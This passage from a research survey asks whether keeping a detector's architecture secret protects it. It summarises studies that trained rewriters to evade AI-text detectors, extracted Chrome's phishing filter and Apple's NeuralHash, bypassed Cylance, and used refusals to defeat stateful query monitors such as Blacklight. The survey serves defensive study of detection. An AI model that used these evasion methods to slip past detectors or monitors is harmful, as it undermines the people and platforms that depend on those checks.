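An owner can also choose features that are hard to alter, which helps even if the adversary knows them. In the digit test, an adversary who had the target model but could change only 18% of the image succeeded 4% of the time, about as rarely as one who didn't know some of the features. Success rose to 34% when the adversary could change 41% of the image, and to 80%, the same as with no limit, at 62%. A limit on what the adversary can change therefore has to be quite tight.

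Chen and colleagues found a similar effect on Drebin. When they could alter only the 104 features for permissions that Android defines, 91% of the altered apps evaded their surrogate but 9% evaded Drebin. When they could also alter the features for permissions that app developers define, 1,450 features in all, 97.7% evaded the surrogate and 74% evaded Drebin. The surrogate had all of Drebin's features in both cases, so hiding features can't explain the difference.

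A file's reputation is useful for the same reason. If it depends on how long a file has been in circulation and how many people have it, an adversary can't improve it by adding data to the file. Suciu and colleagues suggest drawing features from unrelated sources, so that an adversary who controls one source can't control them all. Determined adversaries may still influence such features indirectly, for example by tampering with the lists used to determine reputation, but they can't do this just by editing a file.

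Architecture can also help without being kept secret. Kaspersky describes a monotonic neural network, in which adding sections or strings to a file can only raise its malware score, but gives no test results for this design. Most of these attacks rely on such additions, which wouldn't lower the score even if the adversary knew everything about the network. The adversary would have to remove or rewrite parts of the program without breaking it.

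## Do attacks on one text detector carry over to detectors the attacker cannot inspect?

Keeping a detector's features secret helps most when the adversary can't guess what it measures. Hiding a text detector's architecture can also hide its features, because different kinds of detector rely on different evidence.

Some detectors are trained classifiers. OpenAI's public detector is RoBERTa, a language model that OpenAI trained further to tell human writing from the output of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Other detectors need no examples of machine writing. They use a language model to measure how predictable the words are, since machine text tends to use likelier words than human text. A third kind compares the text's style with that of known samples. Watermark detectors look for a statistical pattern deliberately added to the generator's word choices.

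The attacker also has more freedom with text than with an image or a program, because they can change every sentence of an essay and still make the same points.

### Removing the evidence

Rewriting an essay may remove all the generator's traces, whereas an imperceptible change to a fake portrait leaves most of the picture as it was, so a second detector may still find them. This is easiest to see with watermarks, where the evidence is known exactly. In *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025) tested two watermarks on 2,000 passages each. With thresholds that flagged 1% of human texts, the detectors caught nearly every passage. After another language model paraphrased the passages without any knowledge of the watermarks, the detectors caught only 30% and 61%. The paraphrasing replaced many of the words that carried the pattern and didn't exploit a flaw in either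 detector, so a secret architecture could hardly have prevented it.

With other detectors, plain paraphrasing can make text easier to detect, because the paraphrasing model leaves traces of its own. In the same experiments, it raised the AUC of Fast-DetectGPT, a predictability detector, from 0.67 to 0.87. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) found that light rewriting by a small language model never made ChatGPT's answers harder to detect. Even after heavier rewriting, no detector's AUC fell below 0.857 on one of the paper's two collections of answers.

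An attacker therefore usually needs a way to tell which wordings look human, and a detector can provide one. In an early example, *How Reliable Are AI-Generated-Text Detectors?* (2023) tested detectors using "soft prompts", learned numerical inputs that steer a language model toward text that evades detection. Later attacks trained the language model itself.

### Feedback from one detector at a time

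David and Gervais (2025), in *AuthorMist*, trained six copies of a small language model to paraphrase, rewarding each copy when its assigned detector rated the output as human. Four of the detectors were commercial services that gave scores but did not reveal their models, and two were public. David and Gervais then had each copy rewrite 300 machine-written versions of news summaries and tested the results on all six detectors.

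The table shows the percentage of texts that each detector classified as human-written. Bold figures show results on the detector that supplied the feedback.

| Detector tested | No rewriting | Trained on GPTZero | Trained on Originality.ai | Trained on Sapling | Trained on Winston | Trained on OpenAI | Trained on Hello SimpleAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 4 | **92** | 84 | 41 | 86 | 2 | 10 |
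| Originality.ai | 0 | 44 | **94** | 8 | 68 | 0 | 0 |
| Sapling | 2 | 99 | 100 | **98** | 97 | 2 | 23 |
| Winston | 33 | 100 | 100 | 99 | **100** | 12 | 73 |
| OpenAI (public) | 100 | 19 | 93 | 85 | 52 | **96** | 42 |
| Hello SimpleAI (public) | 50 | 82 | 100 | 95 | 98 | 82 | **98** |
| Average without feedback | | 69 | 95 | 66 | 80 | 20 | 30 |

The rewriter trained on Originality.ai had the highest average success across all six detectors, 95.17%, and excluding Originality.ai itself barely changes that average. Across all the rewriters, success averaged 96% on the detector that supplied feedback and 60% on the others.

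Some of these successes mean little, because OpenAI's detector had passed every text as human before any rewriting, and Hello SimpleAI had passed half. Rewriting sometimes made texts easier for OpenAI's detector to catch; it passed only 19% of those from the rewriter trained on GPTZero. The three detectors that had caught nearly everything beforehand provide a better test. Rewriters trained on other detectors evaded Sapling 64% of the time on average, GPTZero 45% and Originality.ai 24%.

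Most successful transfers to closed detectors came from other closed detectors. Against the four commercial services, the rewriter trained on OpenAI's public detector succeeded 4% of the time on average, compared with 10% for unrewritten texts. The rewriter trained on Hello SimpleAI succeeded 27% of the time. A company that keeps its own model private may therefore still be vulnerable to attackers who train against a competitor's detector by querying it.

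The results without feedback may still reflect some feedback. The system wrote eight versions of each passage and kept the one with the lowest average detector score, and that average may have included the detectors under test. The success rates also depend on where each service sets its threshold, and lower thresholds would have caught more of the rewritten texts. Originality.ai passed 94% of the texts from the rewriter trained on it, yet its AUC was still 0.80, and GPTZero's on the same texts was 0.84.

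### Can a public detector stand in for a closed one?

Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, made a model's own writing harder to detect, without a paraphrasing step. They trained Llama-2, a public language model, to favor whichever of two texts a detector rated as more human. They tested four commercial detectors on text from a model trained to evade OpenAI's public RoBERTa detector and from models trained to evade each commercial detector directly. The figures are AUCs.

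| Service | Original Llama-2 | Trained on the public detector | Trained on the service itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality.ai | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Sapling | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| GPTZero | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Winston | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

Only Originality.ai performed well enough before the attack for the comparison to be informative. Training on the public detector lowered its AUC about four fifths as much as training on Originality.ai itself. Nicks and colleagues find this unsurprising because Originality.ai, like the public detector, used a RoBERTa-like model. Training on the other three services, whose designs may have been less similar to Originality.ai's, lowered its AUC to between 0.79 and 0.82.

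Of these experiments, this comparison comes closest to measuring how much knowing a text detector's architecture helps an attacker. Using a surrogate of similar design lowered the AUC by 0.10 to 0.13 more than using the other surrogates did. But GPTZero and Winston were barely better than guessing on Llama-2's original output, so they may have given poor feedback regardless of their designs.

In the same paper's tests on public detectors, attacks sometimes carried over much better to detectors of the same kind. DetectGPT and DetectLLM both check how slight rewording changes a text's predictability. Training a model to evade DetectGPT lowered DetectLLM's AUC from 0.82 to 0.54 but left the larger RoBERTa classifier slightly better than before, at 0.87. Training against the RoBERTa classifier had no effect on DetectGPT. Yet training against a simple predictability measure, the average rank of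 each word among the likely choices, lowered the RoBERTa classifier's AUC to 0.58. Training against the classifier itself lowered it only to 0.63, although the model trained against the rank measure had also moved further from its original writing.

Nicks and colleagues suggest that strong detectors make the best surrogates because they rely on features that any accurate detector would use. They base this on a trend across five public detectors, with DetectGPT left out as an exception. The AuthorMist results are consistent with this explanation, since Originality.ai was the hardest service to fool without feedback, and training on its feedback produced the most successful rewriter.

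Cheng and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their attack, in which a public detector guides a language model's choice of words as it paraphrases. They argue that good detectors learn to classify the same kind of text as human, because all of them must avoid flagging text that people wrote. Text changed to score as more human on one detector should therefore score as more human on the others. If they're right, an attacker who has another accurate detector doesn't need to know the closed detector's architecture.

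"Adversarial Paraphrasing" tested its attack on eight public detectors, two of them for watermarks. When OpenAI's larger RoBERTa detector guided the paraphrasing, the share of machine texts caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by an average of 87.88%, compared with 30.27% for plain paraphrasing. Across the other seven detectors, the average drop was still about 86%.

Such percentages can make a small change look large. RADAR, a detector trained to resist paraphrasing, caught only 12% of the original texts, so a drop to 4% counts as a 65% reduction, even though its AUC stayed at 0.77. The attack had a larger effect on MAGE, a strong classifier trained on varied data, which caught 77% of the original texts but only 14% of the rewritten ones. Text quality fell slightly. GPT-4o rated the rewrites 4.5 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.75 for plain paraphrases.

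### When the attack loses force

In *StealthRL*, Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) repeated both kinds of attack on nearly 15,000 machine-written texts and got weaker results against MAGE. At a 1% false-positive rate, MAGE caught 84% of the original texts and 72% after plain paraphrasing. A rewriter trained in the style of AuthorMist on OpenAI's detector reduced this to 65%, and a version of Cheng and colleagues' method reduced it to 67%. Feedback from a different detector therefore lowered detection by only 5 to 7 points more than ordinary paraphrasing did. Their version of the second method used the guide only to choose among four finished paraphrases, instead of guiding the wording throughout, which probably explains much of the gap between 67% and the original 14%.

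They trained their own rewriter using two public detectors of different kinds, a classifier and a predictability detector. Of the detectors not used in training, MAGE caught only 9% of the rewriter's output, and Binoculars caught 0.2%, down from 37%. As with images, using a surrogate of each kind seems to work better than using one alone.

But the rewriting damaged the texts, and evidently some of their meaning was lost. On an automatic test of whether the original and the rewrite imply each other, the average score fell from 0.97 for plain paraphrases to 0.32. An automated judge rated the writing quality 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.8. The loss of meaning would matter to a student who has to hand in a correct answer, and perhaps less to someone filling a website with spam.

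Attackers can also learn the quirks of a single surrogate. *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (Tommasel and Rodriguez, 2026) describes two entries in a contest to generate text that unseen detectors would classify as human. The team trained a language model against a RoBERTa-based copy of a leading detector from the previous year. The model fooled this surrogate with 65 of 66 texts, after up to ten attempts at each, but the two entries came sixth and seventh in the contest. The successful texts were shorter, simpler and less varied than those the model wrote before this training. The result shows that transfer was incomplete but not by how much, because a ranking depends on the other entries and doesn't measure how often the unseen detectors were right.

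### Evidence that survives

If an attack removed the signs of machine writing, every detector should do worse. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, tested this by repeating the attack of Nicks and colleagues on three public language models that wrote Reddit comments. Training the models to evade Fast-DetectGPT lowered its AUC from 0.65 to 0.35, and lowered that of Binoculars, which also measures predictability, from 0.66 to 0.34. The AUC of a detector that compares writing style fell only from 0.97 to 0.96.

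The style detector had an advantage because the researchers gave it 100 samples from the original version of each model. But a detector that compares meaning got the same samples and its AUC was only 0.66, so the samples alone can't explain the style detector's success. Knowing about the style detector didn't help the attacker, since its AUC was still 0.96 when the researchers trained the models directly against it. The detector held up because style was hard to change, much like the malware features that an adversary cannot alter by editing a file.

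Rivera Soto and colleagues then built a rewriter that imitates a particular person's style from a few samples while also making the text look less machine-written. It evaded every detector they tested, including those based on style, when the detector had only one document to judge. Averaging scores over many documents by the same author made detection possible again. On Reddit, five documents were enough to detect the earlier attack, but the new one went undetected up to about 50. On blogs, which differed more from the rewriter's training data, the new attack was detected after five.

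These results suggest that rewriting usually weakens the evidence without removing all of it. A school with a student's past essays, or a platform with an account's full history, can collect enough of the remaining evidence to reach a verdict, but a service that sees only one anonymous essay can't.

### Architecture or fresher training data?

Closed detectors do sometimes withstand rewriting tools. David and Gervais also tried DIPPER, a paraphraser that works without feedback from any detector. It got 3% of texts past Originality.ai, 23% past Sapling, 64% past GPTZero and 99% past Winston, which had missed a third of them before paraphrasing. All four companies kept their models closed, so secrecy can't explain the large differences between them. Originality.ai, the most resistant, was also the one whose general design Nicks and colleagues could name, though it may have changed its model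 since their tests.

Training data is a more likely explanation for at least part of the difference. Nicks and colleagues tested two RoBERTa-like detectors on Llama-2's unaltered writing, and Originality.ai had an AUC of 0.99 while OpenAI's larger public detector had 0.84. OpenAI's detector was trained on text from the much older GPT-2. Originality.ai's newer examples may well account for the gap, although the company could also have improved its detector in other ways. The gap narrowed after the researchers trained Llama-2 to evade the public detector, with AUCs falling to 0.69 for Originality.ai and 0.63 for OpenAI's detector.

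Fresh data can't guarantee protection. In *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025), the detector MAGE caught 99% of machine texts at a 5% false-positive rate, but less than 20% after further training shifted the writing style of the models that produced them.

Mamede and colleagues varied architecture and training data separately for deepfakes, but none of these text experiments does. That would require training several architectures on both old and recent machine writing, then attacking them all with the same rewriters. Until someone does this, the success of a closed text detector is poor evidence that keeping its architecture secret protects it.

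A closed detector may also be safer when the attacker's surrogate is out of date. By the time of AuthorMist, OpenAI's public detector classified all unaltered output from newer language models as human. A rewriter trained on it had almost nothing to learn, which may be why it never got a text past Originality.ai. An attacker can avoid this problem by training a current surrogate. *HLPD* (2025) presents a detector built on a language model that its developers trained to prefer human phrasing. They also used that model to choose the most human-looking of 100 slightly edited versions of a text, and the chosen versions lowered GPTZero's reported AI probability by 74%.

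## Can an outsider uncover a hidden architecture, or do without it?

Most of the experiments so far assume that the architecture stays secret and measure how much this protects the detector. But an adversary may be able to find out the architecture, or do without it by using the detector's answers. Both possibilities depend mainly on where the detector runs and who can query it.

### Detectors on users' own computers

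Google's Chrome browser warns users about phishing pages, which imitate the site of a bank or shop to collect passwords. Part of the check is a filter that runs inside the browser to catch pages too new for Google's blacklist. Google had published very little about the filter's design, but the source code of Chromium, the development version of Chrome, is public. For *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (2016), Liang, Su and colleagues read that code and watched the program run. They worked out that the filter was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted rules and converts the total into a score from 0 to 1, and they recovered the weights of all 2,130 rules.

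Google had taken more care to hide the features that the rules looked for, such as words on the page and parts of its web address. The browser stored most of the information about them as hashes, fixed-length codes that can't be directly turned back into the original text. But anyone who guesses the text can hash the guess and see whether the codes match. Liang and colleagues identified 815 of the 1,009 features with about a day of computing. Guessing worked because a phishing filter has to look for words that phishing pages use, and those are easy to guess. It would not have worked on a random 128-bit key.

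The researchers now knew 1,807 of the rules completely and another 196 in part. They altered 100 phishing pages that were then in circulation, and all 100 got past the latest version of Chrome. Adding six terms to an imitation of Chase Bank's login page lowered its score from 0.9986 to 0.2784. They could calculate these scores on their own computer before putting a page online, so Google had no suspicious queries to notice.

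Chrome regularly downloaded an updated model, so Google could change the weights and features at any time. But Google had to send each new model to its adversaries along with everyone else, so the model was not secret in the way Kerckhoffs's replaceable key is.

Liang and colleagues suggested that Google switch to a deep neural network, because nobody would be able to trace its internal features back to particular words. Google later added a convolutional network that judges a small screenshot of the page. In 2023 Miao, Feng and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, extracted this network too (*A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*). With the weights they could calculate how each pixel affected the scores, so they didn't need to understand the network's features. They altered 135 phishing pages that the network had caught, and all of them passed. The 2016 technique also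 still worked on the older part of the filter.

The arguments for open scrutiny assume that owners repair the flaws that outsiders report, but Google apparently hadn't done so here. Miao and colleagues found that two simple defences would have caught most of their altered pages again. Google therefore had a better option than secrecy, at least against these pages.

Cylance sold an antivirus product that used neural networks to judge files on the customer's computer. On 18 July 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber announced that it had analyzed the product and found a way to bypass it. The model relied heavily on the text inside a file and strongly favoured text connected with one game. According to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, adding such text disguised all of the top ten malicious programs for May 2019 and close to 90% of a larger sample of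 384. In Cylance's own tests, the success rate was 50%.

CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public notice, reports that unskilled attackers could use the bypass because they didn't have to rewrite their malware. It also reports that Cylance had combined several models and made some uncommon design choices so that the product would recognize trusted programs. An adversary would have had trouble guessing that design, but the product still relied too much on a few details of the input, a common weakness of machine learning.

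Loeb (2019) notes in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* that Skylight had not warned Cylance before publishing. On 21 July, Cylance sent its customers a patch that removed the features that were easiest to manipulate and added checks for tampering. The CERT Coordination Center still expected that attackers could manipulate the remaining features enough to evade detection, and thought Skylight's method of recovering features would probably work on other companies' products.

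Cylance released a patch three days after the announcement, but outsiders may have learned its secret much earlier. A criminal who had taken the product apart a year before would have had no reason to announce it. Someone could also have quietly worked out Chrome's filter, so the publication date is only the latest date by which someone outside the company knew.

Apple's NeuralHash is a slightly different kind of system. In early August 2021, Apple announced that it would use NeuralHash to look for known images of child sexual abuse among pictures uploaded to iCloud. A neural network on the user's device converts each picture into a 96-bit code, and the system compares that code with the codes of known illegal images. Similar pictures are meant to get similar codes.

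On 18 August, less than three weeks after the announcement, a developer published a working reconstruction of NeuralHash. Within hours someone else claimed to have found a collision, meaning two different pictures with the same code (*NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021) gives the timeline). The network was already present in iOS 14.3, an earlier release of the iPhone's software. AppleInsider's *Outdated Apple CSAM detection algorithm harvested from iOS 14.3* adds that the network's container was named MobileNetV3, which is a well-known public architecture, so anyone who found the file could identify the architecture from its name.

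Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, extracted the network from a Mac and tested what an adversary could do with it. They used 20,580 photographs of dogs to make a stand-in for the list of illegal images, then altered 10,000 ordinary pictures so that each would match a code on the list. They succeeded with 90.8% of the pictures, often with changes that were hard to see. Someone could use such pictures to set off false alarms or make an innocent person look guilty.

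Apple replied that the extracted version was generic and not the final system. It also said that it had always intended researchers to inspect the algorithm, and that a second, private algorithm on its servers would check any account with more than 30 matches before a person looked at it. MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who expected the final version to have collisions too. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* partly agreed with Apple, arguing that the collision was unsurprising and changed little. Apple later withdrew the plan after criticism over privacy and security.

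Nobody extracted Apple's second algorithm, because it wasn't on the phones. An owner who has to ship a detector can therefore keep another one private on a server. But Apple's private algorithm would have examined only accounts that the phones had already flagged. Google's servers similarly check a page only if the filter in the browser finds it suspicious. In both designs, the private detector can correct false alarms, but it never receives what the shipped one misses. To stop evasion, a private detector has to examine inputs that the shipped one has passed.

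### Reading the design from the answers

A platform that runs its detector only on its own servers avoids extraction of this kind, but the detector's outputs can still reveal something about its design. In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, Oh, Augustin and colleagues (2017) trained a model that takes another model's outputs and predicts how that model works.

Oh and colleagues trained 10,000 small networks to recognize handwritten digits, varying the number of layers, filter sizes, training methods and training data. They discarded the inaccurate ones and added some combinations of otherwise identical networks. They then trained the guessing model on 5,000 of the resulting networks and tested it on 1,000 others. For each test network, the model had to predict twelve characteristics from the network's answers to 100 images. The table shows how much the model's accuracy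 depended on the kind of answer.

| What the target returned for each image | Average accuracy over twelve characteristics |
|---|---|
| A probability for every digit | 73.4% |
| All ten digits in order of likelihood | 69.7% |
| Only the least likely digit | 54.4% |
| Only the most likely digit | 39.5% |
| Nothing (random guessing) | 34.9% |

Accurate digit-recognition networks usually agree on the right digit, so their top answers reveal little about how the networks differ. They disagree more about which digit is least likely. A detector with two verdicts doesn't give this information, because the less likely verdict is always the one it didn't return. Returning only the verdict therefore seems to hide a detector's architecture fairly well, at least when the adversary submits ordinary inputs.

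Specially designed inputs revealed more. Oh and colleagues made an image that let them tell, from a network's top answer alone, whether the network used max pooling, a step that shrinks the image between layers. A single query gave the right answer 94.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Because this is a yes-or-no question, a detector's verdict could in principle answer it too. But such images don't look like ordinary uploads, so an attentive owner might notice them.

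The guessing model also worked reasonably well on unfamiliar designs. When it was trained only on networks with two or three layers of each main type and tested on networks with four, it kept 77% to 81% of its advantage over random guessing. A more serious limitation is that the method requires networks trained on the target's own data, which an outsider rarely has. *DREAM* (2023) aims to remove this requirement by learning from networks trained on other kinds of data.

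Oh and colleagues measured how much discovering a model's architecture helps an attack. They used 19 public ImageNet classifiers from five architecture families, such as ResNet and DenseNet. With 100 queries they identified the target's family 90.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They then altered pictures using surrogates chosen with different amounts of knowledge about the target.

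| What the adversary knew | Surrogates used | Pictures the target misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the architecture | One from each of the five families | 82.2% |
| The family predicted from the target's answers | Others from the predicted family | 85.7% |
| The true family | Others from that family | 86.2% |
| The target itself | The target | 100% |

Uncovering the architecture family raised the adversary's success rate by only 3.5 percentage points, and knowing it for certain would have raised it by 4. These rates include pictures that the targets would have misclassified without an attack, about 31% on average. Assuming the attack never corrected one of those errors, uncovering the family raised its success on the other pictures from about 74% to 79%. The gap of almost 14 points between knowing the family and having the target itself comes from the weights and the details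 of the exact network.

The average combines very different results across architecture families. Knowing the target's family raised the misclassification rate from 75% to 87% for ResNets and from 80% to 90% for DenseNets. For SqueezeNets the rate fell from 70% to 64%, presumably because that family had only two members, which left the adversary with a single surrogate.

An adversary who guessed the wrong family did much worse than one who assumed no particular family. For example, attacks built on only one of the VGG families fooled ResNets 47% of the time. As with the deepfake detectors, hiding the family therefore helps mainly against an adversary who assumes one design. The test used 100 pictures and classifiers that choose among a thousand classes, so the benefit for a real detector could be larger or smaller.

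Another way to identify a hidden design is to craft attacks on several kinds of surrogate model and see which attacks fool the target most often. The security company SpecterOps tried this in *Learning Machine Learning Part 3* (2022), on three detectors of disguised scripts for PowerShell, a Windows command language. The surrogate whose attacks transferred at the highest rate matched the target's kind in only one of the three cases, and SpecterOps concluded that the strategy wasn't working well. Some kinds of model make better surrogates and some are easier to fool, so a high transfer rate alone is weak evidence that two designs match.

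An adversary can also infer a detector's architecture from the hardware it runs on. A chip's power use, electromagnetic emissions, timing and memory traffic can reflect the layers of the network it is running, but an adversary has to be close to the device or run a program on the same machine to measure them. This is a realistic concern for a detector on a phone or a shared cloud server, and a smaller one for a platform that runs its detector on its own computers.

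### Attacks that don't need the design

An adversary who can make enough queries may not need to identify the architecture. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot et al., 2017) describes one method in a summary that SpecterOps quotes. The adversary creates some inputs, submits them to the target, trains a local surrogate model on the labels it returns, and builds attacks against the surrogate. In a refined version, the adversary uses each surrogate to find inputs close to where its classification changes, has the target label them, and trains a better surrogate.

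The copy can have a different architecture from the target. It only has to respond to small input changes in much the same way, and training it on the target's judgments, including its mistakes, should help with that. Some of the surrogates in Kaspersky's successful attacks were trained this way.

Copying a detector doesn't always work well. SpecterOps had its PowerShell detectors label 3,000 scripts and trained copies on the verdicts. It could then alter scripts until the copies rated them as very unlikely to be disguised, but the real detectors still caught them. SpecterOps attributed this partly to training the copies on verdicts rather than scores, since a score of 0.73 contains more information than the word "disguised".

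The other method is to search for the target's decision boundary directly. Suppose the adversary sees only the verdicts of the linear detector from earlier, not its weights (2, −1, 0.5, 1). The adversary has a fake that the detector catches and a genuine input that passes, and their scores are 1 apart. Testing the point halfway between them shows which half contains the boundary. After ten such tests, the adversary has an input that passes by less than 0.001.

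From there, the adversary raises each measurement in turn by 0.01. Raising the first, third or fourth changes the verdict to "fake", and raising the second doesn't. These four verdicts reveal the sign of every weight. The signs are enough to lower the fake's score by the full 0.45, so fourteen verdicts in total let the adversary do as well as it could with complete knowledge of the model.

An image needs many more queries. Testing each of 196,608 colour values separately would take nearly 200,000 verdicts, so practical attacks change many values at once in random patterns and average the results. If the boundary is smooth, 1,000 random patterns give a gradient estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is about 0.06. That is slightly better than the 0.05 that can be enough to fool a sensitive detector. The adversary can also take a small step, estimate the gradient again and repeat.

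According to Oh and colleagues, older methods that estimated gradients numerically needed thousands to millions of queries per image. NIST puts recent attacks at under 1,000 queries. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes six common query attacks. None requires knowledge of the target's architecture, and four use only its verdicts.

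Shortly after NeuralHash was extracted, people used the network's gradients to make collisions. In 2026, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* reported NeuralHash collisions found without using the design, by calculating the codes of many pictures of faces. If the codes behaved like random 96-bit numbers, finding a collision would take about 2⁴⁸ calculations, or 280 trillion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found several after 2¹⁶, or about 65,000. They also found near-collisions in Microsoft's PhotoDNA after 25,000 to 131,000 calculations. The weakness came from how the systems treat similar-looking inputs, so keeping the architecture private would not have removed it.

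An adversary who can query a detector freely can make up for not knowing its architecture, as with MaMaDroid and the text detectors that AuthorMist evaded. Hiding the architecture helps more when the owner also restricts the detector's answers.

### Giving fewer and shorter answers

The simplest restriction is to return a verdict without a score. This made Oh and colleagues' predictions much less accurate and probably made SpecterOps's copies worse. An adversary can still search for the boundary using verdicts alone, but the search is slower. In the linear example, an adversary who sees exact scores can read each weight from the change in the score without finding the boundary first.

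Some owners can't keep even the detector's verdicts private, because they sell detection as a service or because a law requires them to offer the public a detection tool. A platform that removes fakes immediately also reveals its verdicts, though delaying the removal helps hide them.

An owner can also limit queries. If a platform allows each account 50 uploads a day, an attack that needs 1,000 queries takes 20 days with one account, but only a day with 20 accounts. Feng and colleagues point out that extra accounts cost an attacker very little, so a limit on each account works only if accounts are hard to get. A platform that checks identities, or one that gives new accounts very few uploads, is better protected than a free public website.

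Rate limits are more effective against methods that need a new search for every fake than against copying the detector. An adversary who copies it makes the queries once and can then use the copy on any number of fakes until the owner changes the detector.

### Watching for related queries

A boundary search submits many inputs that are almost the same, so an owner can look for that pattern and refuse to answer.

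People who protect digital watermarks faced this problem before most owners of machine-learning systems did. An attacker can alter a watermarked picture repeatedly until a detector no longer finds the mark. In *Forgotten Siblings* (2018), Quiring, Arp and Rieck show that this is mathematically the same problem as evading a classifier. They borrowed a defence from watermarking, a detector that remembers past queries, and found that it could hinder the copying of decision trees.

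*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed monitoring of this kind against adversarial examples. The monitor converts each query into a short summary and compares it with stored summaries of earlier queries. If two are too similar, the system refuses to answer or bans the account. The early version kept a separate record for each account, so an adversary could avoid detection by spreading queries over several accounts.

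Blacklight, a later monitor, compares queries from all accounts. Its developers reported that none of the standard attacks succeeded against it. Assuming that it would have to clear its memory daily, they estimated that an adversary who waited for each reset would need about three years to complete the fastest attack. Disguising the queries with small rotations or noise didn't help much, because changes large enough to fool the monitor also spoiled the information the adversary was trying to collect.

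Feng and colleagues then found a way to use the monitor's refusals to evade it. The adversary learns from a refusal that the latest query was too similar to an earlier one. Their method uses the first few refusals to estimate how different the queries have to be, then adjusts the rest of the search to keep them that different. Against Blacklight and three other monitors, it raised the success rate of the best attacks from nearly 0% to almost 100% on several datasets, with a practical number of queries. The adversary didn't need to know which monitor the owner used or whether there was one.

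In effect, the owner had two secrets, the detector's design and the monitor's rule for similarity, and the adversary could learn enough about the rule from the refusals for the attack to succeed. Feng and colleagues tried several changes to the monitors, but the attacks still succeeded at a high rate. The method works only if the adversary can recognize a refusal or a ban. A platform that reviewed suspicious accounts later, without refusing individual uploads, would give the adversary less to learn from, but it would also let the adversary get further in the search before it acted.

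A stricter rule can also raise more false alarms. When a news photograph spreads online, thousands of people may upload it with slightly different crops and compression, and a strict monitor could mistake them for one attacker. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analyze this trade-off between detection and false alarms, and prove upper limits on the share of attack queries that a broad class of monitors can detect. An owner can choose a better way to summarize the inputs, but can't avoid the trade-off just by adjusting the threshold.

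When a detector catches a fake, the platform has a reason to slow down or suspend the account that submitted it. The owner of an ordinary image classifier gets no such warning, because there is nothing suspicious about submitting a picture of a dog and getting the answer "dog". Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that researchers should therefore count the queries that the detector flags, and not just the total.

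An adversary searching close to a boundary has to expect many "fake" verdicts. In the linear example, three of the four small changes at the boundary produced one. Debenedetti and colleagues found that existing verdict-based attacks make so many flagged queries that they would probably fail against a system that punishes such queries. They then designed attacks that make 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries.

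Suppose an attack needs 1,000 queries, the detector flags half of them, and the platform closes an account after three flagged uploads. The adversary would use up 167 accounts on a single fake. With 7.3 times fewer flagged queries, the number falls to 23. That may still be too many for a student with one altered portrait, but affordable for a group that buys accounts in bulk. Debenedetti and colleagues say that designing attacks that work when flagged queries are penalized is an open problem. Their results and those of Feng and colleagues date from 2023, and newer attacks or monitors may have made such attacks easier or harder.

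Even if queries are expensive, an adversary can test attacks offline on surrogate models and submit only the most promising results. If those uploads are few and look different from one another, a monitor has little to compare. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* therefore proposes combining the monitor with a separate defence against transfer attacks.

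## Can a defence be built on secrecy?

*PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) is a defence against transfer attacks. The owner keeps the model's weights secret, limits queries in the usual ways, and trains the model to resist attacks made with public models. This is the best case for building on secrecy, because the owner relies on secrecy only against attacks that secrecy can stop, and trains the model to resist the others.

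PubDef is designed to defend against an adversary who can download any public model for the task and attack it with any known method. The adversary doesn't know the target's weights or training data, can't train or fine-tune a model, and can submit some altered inputs but not the long series that a query attack needs. The project's web page, *Defending Against Transfer Attacks From Public Models*, describes this as the attack that takes the fewest resources and predicts that it will be the most common.

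### Choosing what to train against

Sitawarin and colleagues treat the contest as a game in which the adversary picks a public model and an attack method, and the owner picks a defence. The owner's payoff is the target model's accuracy on the altered pictures.

In the simpler version, the owner trains a separate model against each possible attack and chooses among them at random. Suppose there are two attacks and two models. Each model classifies 90% of pictures correctly under the attack it trained on but 50% under the other. An owner who always used the same model would get 50% accuracy, because the adversary would switch to the other attack. Choosing between the models with equal probability guarantees 70%. Sitawarin and colleagues calculated that the best random mixture would achieve 73.0% with four public models and one attack method.

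In the more complex version, the owner can train one model against a mixture of attacks. Nobody knows an efficient way to find the best strategy for this game, so Sitawarin and colleagues tried giving the four attacks equal weight. The resulting model scored between 90.4% and 96.3%, depending on the attack, which was much better than a random choice among four specialists.

The owner must still decide which public models to include. One might expect a variety of architectures to matter most, but the way the public models had been trained mattered more. Sitawarin and colleagues sorted them into four groups:

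- models with ordinary training;
- models with adversarial training against changes limited at each pixel;
- models with adversarial training against changes limited in overall size;
- models trained to cope with corrupted pictures, such as blurred ones.

PubDef trains against four public models, one from each group, or three where no public model with the overall-size training was available. On CIFAR-10, leaving out the corruption-trained model lowered accuracy under the strongest attack by 31.7 percentage points, and leaving out the ordinary model lowered it by 5.2. Training against all 24 public models instead of four raised accuracy under attack by only about a point and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by about the same amount.

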